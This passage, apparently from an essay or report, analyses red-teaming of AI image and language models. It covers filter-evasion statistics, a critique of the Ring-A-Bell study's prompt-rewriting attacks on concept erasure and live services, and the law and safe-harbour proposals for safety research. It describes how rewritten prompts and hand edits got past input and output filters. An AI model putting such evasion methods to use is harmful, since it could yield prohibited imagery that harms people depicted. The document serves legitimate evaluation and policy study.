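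A filter can also use transfer to detect attacks. Cai and colleagues first give each prompt to a very small language model and use a classifier to check its draft answers. Harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft, while prompts prepared to break a large model often produce at least a few. Compared with a filter that checked only the prompt, this reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for one attack method but only about 8% for another, and it was just as accurate on harmless prompts. Inputs that work on many different models are useful to an attacker working offline, but this kind of filter is presumably more likely to catch them.

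A service can change after the tester has finished preparing, as OpenAI's image service did between two releases in 2026, and a provider can also alter a filter without announcing it. The stored set of agent attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which gives some idea of how much a new model can matter. Part of this gap arises because the set included attacks that participants had found on the older model. At most 369 attacks were of this kind, and even if all of them worked again, the older model's rate for the remaining attacks would still be about 36%. Both models were publicly named, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of unannounced changes.

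An attack may also fail after an update by chance. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same models where they had originally worked, and many failed the second time. A tester who got one success in March and one failure in April can't tell whether the provider fixed anything. To find out, the tester would need to have repeated the input several times before the update.

One weakness of stored sets is that developers can train on them. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a public filter that scored a perfect 1.0 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but zero on a set it had not seen. The score, F1, combines missed attacks and false alarms. The paper concludes that the filter had memorised published attacks. However, the paper promotes a filter of its own, and another public filter scored only 0.137 on the unseen set, so that set may have been hard. Still, when a service blocks a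 famous prompt, a tester cannot tell from that result alone whether the filter has learned to recognise the type of request or only that wording.

The error usually makes a service look safer than it is. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that fixed prompt sets can overestimate how well erasure works, because edited models still draw the forbidden subject when asked for it indirectly. One remedy is to keep the test inputs private, though outsiders then have to trust the people who run the test. The organisers of the 2025 agent competition planned a private leaderboard for their stored attacks, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to those attacks.

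### From a local success to a live one

For a live service with an input filter and an output filter, the chance of success is:

P(live success) = P(passes input filter) × P(model produces the content, given that) × P(passes output filter, given both)

The words "given that" and "given both" matter because the output filter may catch a larger or smaller share of pictures from prompts odd enough to have passed the input filter than of ordinary explicit pictures. Even if a provider's test showed that the filter catches nearly all ordinary explicit pictures, it would not show how well the filter works on pictures from those odd prompts.

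Suppose that 60% of a tester's prompts pass the input filter, the model produces prohibited images for half of those, and 20% of these images pass the output filter. Each attempt then has a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06 chance of success. If attempts are independent, the tester needs about 17 live attempts per success on average, but 17 attempts would all fail about 35% of the time. The tester would need 49 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

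The provider can see most of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, the input filter blocks 40. The model turns 30 of the remaining prompts into harmless pictures and 30 into prohibited ones, and the output filter blocks 24 of the prohibited pictures. If the service suspends an account after 20 blocked requests, as in the earlier example, the account lasts for about 31 attempts and yields about two prohibited pictures.

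The tester sees only 64 refusals, 30 harmless pictures and six prohibited ones from the 100 attempts, because a refusal usually doesn't show which filter caused it. A second service could produce the same results with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.6. Its input filter would be stricter and its output filter much weaker, so its developer would need to fix something different. An outsider can report how often a service fails but may need the provider's logs to find the weak layer.

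The assumption of independence is often wrong, because a filter may return the same result for the same text every time. Suppose the input filter in the first example always passes the same 60% of prompts and always blocks the other 40%. A tester who repeats a prompt from the first group will succeed once in ten attempts on average, while a tester who repeats one from the second group will never succeed. The 6% figure is then the average success rate for a tester who sends many different prompts once each.

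Offline, with a stand-in that has no filters, the tester measures only how often the model produces the content. If the stand-in behaves exactly like the real model, that rate is 50% in this example, more than eight times the live rate. If the provider improved its output filter so that it let through 2% of prohibited pictures instead of 20%, the live rate would fall to 0.6%, but the offline result would still be 50%.

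### What offline work saves and what it loses

Some experiments would be almost impossible on a live service. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 models, more than two million answers in total. On a commercial service, an outsider would have to pay for each request and would add a lot of traffic to a system other people use. The provider would also have good reason to suspend the account long before the experiment finished. Local work needs suitable hardware, which can be expensive for large models, but a further thousand attempts then require little more than electricity and time. Working locally also reduces the number of live requests that might break the provider's terms of service.

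Repeatability is the strongest scientific reason for working offline. A downloaded model stays the same until somebody changes the files, so another researcher can check the result on the same model years later. A live service may have changed by then, and its answers can vary even without an update. Angell and colleagues cite evidence that versions of GPT-4 gave different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should have removed the randomness.

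A result that others can repeat may still measure the wrong thing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests, and acknowledges that it can't establish how far the findings apply to deployed systems. The same language model judged the results and, in some attacks, also wrote the prompts or guided the search. An attack adapted to the judge may score well without producing anything harmful. Angell and colleagues had a related problem with weaker judges, which counted answers as successful jailbreaks merely because the model hadn't refused. This made transfer look much more common than it was.

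Offline testing is less realistic for an outsider than for a developer. A developer has the actual model and filters, so its staff can run a private copy of almost the whole service, lacking little except account enforcement and the behaviour of real users. An outsider has neither the model nor the filters, and can't be sure whether a test overstates or understates how well an attack would work. The missing filters make an attack look more effective than it is, but a small stand-in model may also fail to follow a complicated instruction that the larger commercial model would carry out.

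For outsiders, offline tools are best for finding candidate attacks and discarding the hopeless ones, but any claim about the service has to rest on live attempts. A few attempts may be enough to show that an attack works, since this takes only one clear success on a known date, but showing that it doesn't work takes more. If the true success rate is 6% and attempts are independent, a tester who stops after 20 has a 29% chance of seeing no success and might wrongly report that the service resisted the attack. After 50 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

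## The Ring-A-Bell study and how to read its numbers

Ring-A-Bell, a 2023 tool that prepares prompts using only a text encoder, is a useful example because its developers tested it on open models and live services and published figures for both. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports the results and appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The live tests date from September 2023, so their results are historical. OpenAI, for example, has since moved from DALL·E 2 through DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT Images.

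### The attacker, the prompts and the judges

Hsu and colleagues assume an attacker who can type prompts into an image model but can't see its weights. Ring-A-Bell suits this attacker because it rewrites existing prompts offline, using a CLIP text encoder. The open models in the study were all versions of Stable Diffusion that also process prompts with CLIP encoders, so the tool's encoder closely resembled theirs.

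Hsu and colleagues started with 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to make image models produce inappropriate pictures. They ran the original and rewritten prompts on plain Stable Diffusion and on seven versions with a safeguard against such content. Among the safeguards, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is a form of concept erasure that retrains part of the model. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights unchanged and steers each picture away from the forbidden subject as the model generates it. SLD-Max is the strongest of the three SLD settings in the study. In some runs, a safety checker also examined the finished picture and could block it.

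In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone with the model's files can remove a safeguard like SLD. A home user could also run plain Stable Diffusion and not need an attack. The results on open models therefore matter mainly to a company that hosts such a model and lets customers reach it only through prompts.

The model drew one picture per prompt from a fixed random starting point, and a program judged it. For nudity, the judge was NudeNet, a detector that looks for particular exposed body parts. For violence, it was Q16, a classifier that decides whether a picture is inappropriate. The attack success rate is then:

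attack success rate = pictures the judge counts as successes ÷ all pictures

The table gives the rates for the plain model and for two of the safeguards. In the last column, a prompt counts as a success if any of three differently prepared versions of it worked.

| Model and subject | Safety checker | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell, one try | Ring-A-Bell, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, nudity | No | 52.63% | 93.68% | 97.89% |
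| ESD, nudity | No | 12.63% | 35.79% | 55.79% |
| ESD, nudity | Yes | 5.26% | 9.47% | 22.11% |
| SLD-Max, nudity | No | 2.11% | 42.11% | 57.89% |
| Plain model, violence | No | 60.4% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| ESD, violence | No | 42.4% | 54% | 86% |
| SLD-Max, violence | No | 16% | 19.2% | 40.4% |

### From 12 pictures to 34

Against ESD without the checker, the tool raised the nudity rate from 12.63% to 35.79%, or from 12 pictures to 34 with 95 prompts and one picture each. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, is about 7% to 21% for the original prompts and about 27% to 46% for the rewritten ones. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

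Both sides of the comparison use the same 95 prompts, which makes the evidence a little stronger. In the worst case for the tool, all 12 prompts that worked in their original form failed after rewriting, so 34 prompts improved and 12 got worse. If rewriting were as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 600.

The result for violence against SLD-Max is much weaker. The rate rose from 16% to 19.2%, or from 40 to 48 of 250 pictures, and the intervals of about 12% to 21% and 15% to 25% overlap widely. The strength of the evidence depends on which prompts succeeded, but the paper reports only totals. If the 48 successes included all of the original 40, eight prompts improved and none got worse, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two groups shared no prompts, a difference of eight could easily be luck.

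The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts, not from using a single random starting point or choosing which version of the tool to report. Hsu and colleagues tried four versions that differed in one setting, and the nudity rates against ESD ranged from 14.74% to 35.79%. The main result uses the best version, while the worst was barely better than the original prompts. Picking the best version on the same 95 prompts probably makes it look somewhat better than it would on new ones. An attacker working entirely offline also couldn't know which version to pick, because comparing them requires the target's responses.

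Some of the rise is unrelated to getting around a safeguard. Rewriting the prompts raised the nudity rate from 52.63% to 93.68% even on plain Stable Diffusion, which had no removal method to defeat. The rewritten prompts evidently push the model more strongly toward nudity than the originals. ESD's loss of effectiveness is better measured by comparing it with the plain model on the same prompts. With the original prompts, ESD cut the number of nude pictures from 50 to 12, or 76%. With the rewritten ones, it cut the number from 89 to 34, or 62%. ESD did become less effective, but by less than the near-tripling of the attack's success rate suggests.

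For violence, this measure leads to the opposite conclusion, because ESD removed a larger share of violent pictures under attack than without it, even though the attack success rate went up. ESD reduced violent pictures from 151 to 106 (30%) with the original prompts and from 241 to 135 (44%) with the rewritten ones. QF-Attack, an earlier tool that also works from a text encoder, scored 56% against ESD on violence, slightly more than Ring-A-Bell's 54%.

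Hsu and colleagues claim that their prompts raise the success rate by more than 30% for most removal methods. If they mean percentage points, the claim holds for nudity without the checker, where the rate rose by more than 30 points for six of the seven protected versions, though three of these exceeded 30 by only half a point. For violence, the rate rose that much for only three of the seven. Two of the seven gave little protection even against the original prompts. One of them, Concept Ablation, produced nudity from 58.95% of those prompts, more than the plain model did. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that these two methods don't remove the content effectively and include them for completeness.

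The safety checker changed the nudity results more than any removal method's failure did. With the checker on, the count against ESD rose from five pictures to nine, and the intervals overlap (about 2% to 12% and 5% to 17%). The checker did little against violence, where Ring-A-Bell's rate against ESD fell only from 54% to 49.2%. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) give a likely reason in *UnsafeBench*: Stable Diffusion's filter relies on a list of 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude" and "sex".

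### Three tries against one

The nudity rate against ESD rises from 35.79% to 55.79%, or 53 of the 95 prompts, when any success in three configurations counts. The higher figure is the share of prompts that worked at least once, not the share of pictures that were successes, so the increase doesn't mean the model is more vulnerable.

If an input works with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Three independent attempts at 35.79% would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. The study's figure is lower, presumably because some prompts are easier than others and the three configurations weren't equally effective.

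The original prompts had only one try each. If they had also had three, from different random starting points, their rate could have risen from 12.63% to as much as 33% without any attack, or stayed at 12.63% if the same 12 prompts had kept succeeding and the rest had kept failing. The gap of 43 percentage points between 12.63% and 55.79% may therefore shrink to about 22 in a comparison with equal numbers of tries, which the study doesn't include.

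An any-of-three rate suits an attacker who needs only one picture, such as the persistent evader. But a comparison is unfair if one side gets more chances than the other.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in research on language models. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 answers per request for its own jailbreak and a single answer for the rival.

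Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often plain requests succeed if they are simply repeated. They sent 160 of them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 attempts each, and the best of them reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreaks scored well below 83%. Developers of a new attack should therefore have to show that it beats plain prompts given the same number of tries.

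### What the judges counted

An automatic judge makes two kinds of error. It misses some prohibited pictures and flags some harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these errors enter the result:

measured rate = (share of prohibited pictures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless pictures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose, with invented error rates, that a judge catches 80% of nude pictures and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A measured rate of 12.63% would then mean a true rate of about 4%, since most of the flagged pictures would be false alarms. A measured rate of 35.79% would mean a true rate of about 37%. The tool would have raised the true rate nearly tenfold, while the measured rate rose about threefold.

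The errors may also differ between the two sets of pictures. If the judge wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless pictures from rewritten prompts, perhaps because odd prompts produce odd pictures, the true rate behind 35.79% would be about 26%. Chouldechova and colleagues report a similar concern about language models, where nonsensical attack text may cause confused answers that judges mistake for successes. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have made both kinds of error but don't estimate how often.

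Qu and colleagues tested such judges on about 10,000 pictures that people had labelled. On AI-made pictures, NudeNet had an F1 score of 0.596 for sexual content and Q16 had 0.612 for violence, where 1 is perfect. Both scored somewhat higher on images that weren't AI-made, at 0.650 and 0.693. NudeNet was trained on real-world images and often missed nudity in an artistic style. However, Qu and colleagues appear to have tested a version of NudeNet that classifies whole pictures, while the Ring-A-Bell study used the detector, so NudeNet's score here doesn't apply directly to that study.

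Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree. Agreement among the three annotators was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Scores also depend on how testers run the judge. The developers of ShieldGemma-2, another image classifier, reported an F1 of 64.2% for sexual content on this benchmark, but *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 76.68% from an independent test of the same classifier.

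The definition of nudity can change the result even more than errors do. Hsu and colleagues compared their tool with P4D, a rival that needs the target model's weights, and scored the results with two detectors. Their own counts only certain exposed body parts. The one P4D's developers had used also counts some pictures that Hsu and colleagues consider generally safe. P4D's success rate against ESD was 21.05% with the first detector and 66.31% with the second.

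The table with these figures attributes the higher rates to the stricter judge, which contradicts the text, so its labels are probably swapped. Ring-A-Bell's scores in the row with the higher rates are also identical to its any-of-three scores from the main results, for all five safeguards. The comparison may therefore have changed the number of tries along with the judge, in which case it doesn't show which tool is better.

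Q16 checks for inappropriate pictures in general. Ring-A-Bell scored 66% against ESD when Hsu and colleagues aimed it only at bloody scenes, and 54% when they included guns and robbery. They suggest that blood is especially easy for Q16 to detect. The score therefore depends partly on what Q16 can detect, and a safeguard that removed blood but left other violence might look better than it is. Neither judge applies any provider's rules, so the study counts a nude or inappropriate picture as a success even if a particular service would allow it.

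### How much of the attack was offline

The study's live tests covered Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL. Hsu and colleagues chose the prompts from those they had prepared for the open models. Filters on the first three services blocked nearly all of the unedited nudity prompts. The researchers then edited the prompts by hand and used a trick from earlier research on evading filters, after which all four services produced nude pictures.

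The preparation for the attack on these three services was offline, but the attack as a whole was not. The prompts that worked combined the tool's output with the researchers' edits, and the only way to find out which edits get past a filter is to send them to the service. Repeating the attack would have required the tool, some skill with words and enough live requests to learn what each service blocked.

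The paper gives no attack success rates for the live services. Its table shows the average number of adaptations, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a prompt needed before it produced the subject. For nudity, the averages were 36.75 on Midjourney, 44.5 on DALL·E 2, 33.5 on Gen-2 and 1.33 on Stable Diffusion XL. For violence, they were 5.25, 35.5, 4.5 and zero, in the same order. On the three stricter services, the nudity averages exceed the number of tokens in the prepared prompts, so the researchers must have added text as well as changing it.

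These figures allow a rough ranking. DALL·E 2 took the most work for both subjects, and Stable Diffusion XL took almost none. Hsu and colleagues attribute DALL·E 2's resistance to checks on both the prompt and the picture and to OpenAI's removal of adult content from the training data. But the number of edits doesn't give a success rate. The averages seem to include only prompts that eventually worked, so a service bypassed by every prompt and one bypassed by one in a hundred could have the same average. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the researchers tried, how many they gave up on or how many requests they sent. Midjourney's averages could have come from as few as four prompts.

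The paper proves that each service could produce such pictures in September 2023. Chouldechova and colleagues accept showing that a failure is possible as a legitimate use of red-teaming, and criticize comparisons of rates instead. Hsu and colleagues go further when they call their results "conclusive" evidence that removal methods and online services need an overhaul, but the evidence doesn't show how often the services failed.

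In a side test on DALL·E 2, Hsu and colleagues checked whether the hand edits and the filter trick could have worked without Ring-A-Bell. They used a single prompt and reported counts for four combinations, with five runs each. The original prompt failed all five times with the trick alone and all five times with the trick and the edits together. The rewritten prompt succeeded three times with the trick alone and five times with both. They conclude that the two techniques don't produce prohibited pictures when applied to the original prompt.

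Five failures can't establish that, because a prompt that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in about 5% of cases. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 45%. The contrast between five successes and none is better evidence. If the two prompts were equally likely to work, a split that complete would occur less than 1% of the time, whereas a split of three successes to none would occur about one time in six. Ring-A-Bell therefore probably helped with this prompt, but one prompt can't show how much it would help with others.

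### What the researchers released

Hsu and colleagues published their code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, and linked to it in the paper. They put a content warning on the first page and blurred the pictures to protect readers. But beside the pictures they printed several working prompts in full, including some that had worked on live services, and anyone can copy these.

In two short remarks on misuse, the researchers acknowledge that a malicious person could use the tool and say that its purpose is to expose weaknesses. Elsewhere, they present ease of use as an advantage, noting that any user could take the stored concepts, create prompts offline "and further deploy them online". They don't discuss who might do so, or whether they considered withholding anything.

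Access to the finished prompts is slightly more restricted than access to the code. *RingABell Nudity*, a dataset of nudity prompts that the tool generated, is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Anyone can find the page, but visitors have to log in and accept conditions before they can open the files. The profile of Hsu, the paper's first author, lists an update in May 2024 and 285 rows, which would be three sets of 95. The restriction achieves little while the code that generates new prompts is open to everyone.

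Researchers customarily tell companies about security flaws before publishing them, but neither the main text nor the appendices mention giving Midjourney, OpenAI, Runway or Stability AI such notice. The project page, *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods For Diffusion Models?* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), names DALL·E and Midjourney among the models the tool can attack and repeats the content warning, but doesn't mention any notice either. The researchers may have contacted the companies without writing about it, so readers can't tell whether any provider had a chance to fix the problem before publication.

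### How the tool did in later tests

Other researchers have since compared their own attacks with Ring-A-Bell or used it to test new safeguards, so they have a stake in how well it performs. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Ring-A-Bell's rewritten prompts are unreadable and therefore easy for text filters to detect. Against one such filter, rewriting reduced the share of prompts that got through. The paper promotes a competing tool that writes readable prompts, but its explanation fits what happened on the live services in 2023.

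A later live test had a more mixed result. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tried several tools on DALL·E 3, with ten prompts from each category of risky content, and Ring-A-Bell scored between 0.45 and 0.53 on the paper's three measures of effectiveness. The 2023 remark that nearly everything was blocked concerned nudity, while the later scores cover several subjects, so the two results are not directly comparable. DALL·E 3 also rewrites users' prompts before drawing, so the image model may not have received the text that the tool prepared.

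The choice of judge has mattered as much for open models with concept removal as it did in the original study. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), another paper that promotes a rival attack, tested Ring-A-Bell against five such models. An automatic nudity detector counted between 2% and 61% of the attempts as successes, depending on the model. The rate was zero for all five under a stricter test, which also required the picture to meet thresholds for quality and for matching the request. A high score from a detector alone can therefore include pictures that are useless to an attacker, although a crude picture might still harm a victim.

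Later papers also reuse the prompts as a fixed test set. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses three published sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts to check a new removal method. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports success rates under Ring-A-Bell from 13.38% to 83.10% for different removal methods, and notes that the method slightly more robust than its own did more damage to the model's other abilities. These rates are comparable with the 35.79% from 2023 only if the prompts, the judge and the number of tries were the same.

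Most of this evidence concerns older models. Kumar and colleagues note that researchers have mostly evaluated retraining methods, the group that includes ESD, on image models with an earlier design. Their own removal method works on newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, and they report that it resists several kinds of adversarial prompt.

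## Permission to test and the law on what a test produces

The Ring-A-Bell researchers prepared their prompts offline but had to send them to four commercial services to find out whether they worked. Anyone planning a similar study first needs to settle whether they may probe the live service, whether they may create the prohibited content at all, even on a private machine, and whether the test could reach people or computers that have nothing to do with it. The provider's consent settles only the first question. A company can't permit a crime or consent on behalf of others whose systems the test reaches.

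### What a provider can do to an uninvited tester

People who open an account with a commercial AI service accept its terms of service, a contract that usually includes a usage policy listing forbidden uses. If the policy forbids bypassing the filters, a jailbreak violates the contract whatever the tester's motive, and the provider can close the account or sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the work that had uncovered jailbreaks and weaknesses in image models. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one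 co-author, the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation while he was investigating what he and Gary Marcus called the company's "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard if the provider has also banned the tester's credit card and email address.

Most of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors withhold many details to protect anonymity. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who decided not to do such research, so nobody can tell from it how many gave up. Those who went ahead had an incentive to choose milder attacks, or to test text instead of more provocative images. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack locally without risking an account. Some researchers therefore work offline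 because of providers' terms, even when a live test would answer their question better.

### Hacking law and copyright law in the United States

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Companies can sue under it, and many violations are also crimes. It is uncertain how the law applies to someone with a valid account who types a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risk to testers is real. They point to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which OpenAI tried to have dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

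In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people under this law for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to promote security or safety. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover a tester looking for hate speech or sexual pictures, since these aren't security flaws in the usual sense. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, says the policy reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

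Testers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technological measures, such as the encryption on a DVD, that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, including research on biased or sexually explicit outputs. The Office refused, but its reasons mostly favour testers.

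In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, thought the research probably made fair use of any copyrighted software involved, but concluded that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the methods the researchers had described.

She considered three barriers that researchers said they needed to get past. A login system controls access, so a tester who hacked into one could violate section 1201. But a suspended tester who opens a new account is still using valid credentials, and most district courts don't count that as circumvention. Rate limits only require users to slow down, so a tester who spaces out requests is closer to obeying the limit than circumventing it. Filters and safety training don't require a key or password, and an almost endless variety of prompts gets through them. The service appears to process a jailbreak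 prompt like any other, and the tester may defeat the purpose of the filter but doesn't disable it.

Perlmutter also found that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' main problem, because the provider would still control the service and could suspend them. She cited Longpre and colleagues' own point that legal protection doesn't stop suspensions. She also quoted their explanation of why Llama appeals to researchers, and noted that nobody had given an example of section 1201 hindering research on open models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024), the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted her recommendation in full.

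The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that a company threatening to sue under section 1201 over a jailbreak prompt now has a weak case. But the U.S. Copyright Office gave no exemption for research on bias, so someone who breaks encryption to study it may still be liable. Security researchers do have an exemption, which the Office renewed without opposition in the same round of rulemaking.

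The decision doesn't give testers permission either. In a footnote on testers who open new accounts or break the terms of service, Perlmutter wrote, "This is not an approval of this conduct." Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address the issue. Her conclusions depend on evidence that she described in places as thin, and a court with a fuller account of how a service works could disagree. The next rulemaking is due in 2027.

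### The safe harbour proposal

Providers control suspensions and most lawsuits, so Longpre and colleagues ask them to promise not to use either against good-faith research. Their proposal extends the Justice Department's idea of good faith beyond security to research on any behaviour that a usage policy forbids. It has a legal part and a technical part.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to threaten or sue researchers who follow its published rules. It treats their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law, makes no claim against them under the copyright act for bypassing its protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will say that the research was in good faith.

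The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, even when their findings could embarrass it. The company also offers an access programme with independent review of applications, a transparent way to appeal against a suspension, and reinstatement for researchers it wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers test only the systems that the rules cover and avoid disrupting them or harming their users. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They don't deliberately look at other people's data, and if a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy.

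Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved "final and sole discretion" over this in their policies. A company embarrassed by a researcher's finding would therefore also decide whether the researcher had acted in good faith.

The paper compares Cohere with the six developers whose terms it criticises. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises the paper's finding that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. Existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security problems, such as someone getting into another user's account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, and the paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

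Two companies had gone somewhat further. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though it remained unclear what this covered. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and adversarial attacks through its programming interface if testers disclosed their findings. It made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary that the researchers behind the proposal published with the Knight First Amendment Institute.

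### What developers offer in 2026

HackerOne (2026) turned much of the legal half into a standard text that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced on 20 January. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support researchers against claims by others. HackerOne's customer guidance, *Safe Harbor*, lists attempts to get past a model's safeguards among the research covered. It also adopts Longpre and colleagues' position that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was done in good faith, and can't later withdraw protection from research that already had it.

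However, customers have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one, for conventional security research, by default in new programmes. The announcement lists well-known customers, including Anthropic, but doesn't identify any company that has adopted the AI safe harbour. Neither document mentions account suspensions, so a tester could be safe from a lawsuit and still lose access during a study. HackerOne also sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in making such testing easier.

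The large developers have mostly kept their own arrangements. On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes good-faith security research and directs people to its bug bounty. CyberScoop reports that the company also selects outside red-teamers through applications, commissions their work and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for safety and misuse. These routes help the people OpenAI accepts, but OpenAI still decides who tests and, for commissioned work, what they test.

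Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. This limit is sensible for a flaw that exposes customers' data, because one successful break-in shows that the flaw exists and a second would only do more harm. It is less suited to measuring how often a jailbreak works, which takes many attempts. If Anthropic applied the policy to jailbreaks and read it strictly, a tester could report a jailbreak but not measure its success rate.

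### Could a misuser claim to be a researcher?

Developers have reason to be careful with these promises, because a researcher and a misuser may send the same request, and a misuser would claim to be doing research if that kept an account open. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with the technical safe harbour.

Proponents of a safe harbour for researchers argue that it wouldn't help misusers any more than the present system does. They say protection should depend on what people do, which someone can check afterwards. To qualify, a researcher would have to follow the rules, report the flaw and be able to justify the work in court. A person who made degrading pictures of a former colleague and shared them would fail that check, so the company could still sue.

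I find no fault with that for lawsuits, which come after the event, when there is evidence to examine.

The reply is weaker for suspensions, because a provider has to decide whether to block an account while requests are still arriving. The persistent evader in the earlier example had a 55% chance of success within the limit of 40 blocked requests. If the provider kept the accounts open for 200 attempts because the evader claimed to be a researcher, the chance would rise to about 98%, and any check would come after the evader had the picture.

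Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to run the technical safe harbour. Under the first, a trusted outside body, such as a university or a non-profit, approves researchers before they start. The provider can trace requests to that body, which is responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The evader would be unlikely to get approval, but so would many hobbyists. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a company could choose only a few partners or leave out its critics.

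Under the other approach, the provider keeps suspending accounts as usual but must hear appeals and reinstate genuine researchers. This doesn't help the evader, because the limit of 40 blocked requests still applies. Suspensions interrupt honest testers' work, and the service may change before they get their accounts back.

Strictly enforcing the terms of service, with no protection for researchers, can discourage people who would report a flaw more than those who would exploit it. Misusers already ignore the terms and may see a lost account as a minor loss, while researchers often need their accounts for other work.

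### When the output itself is illegal

A tester who works entirely offline has no provider to monitor requests or suspend the account. Downloaded models still come with licences. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, ended access for anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, but such disputes are a small part of the problem. The law on the content a test produces also applies offline.

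For many tests, the law on what they produce hardly matters. A gory picture, or a nude picture of an invented adult, breaks many providers' rules but is legal to make in many countries. Testing whether a model will produce sexual images of children carries more legal risk. Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly prompting a model for certain content, especially pictures and video, can be illegal in some jurisdictions, even for red-teaming. The safe harbour they propose would not protect testers from prosecution, because it covers only civil liability. They recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for this kind of testing. They note that protection from prosecution may need a statute.

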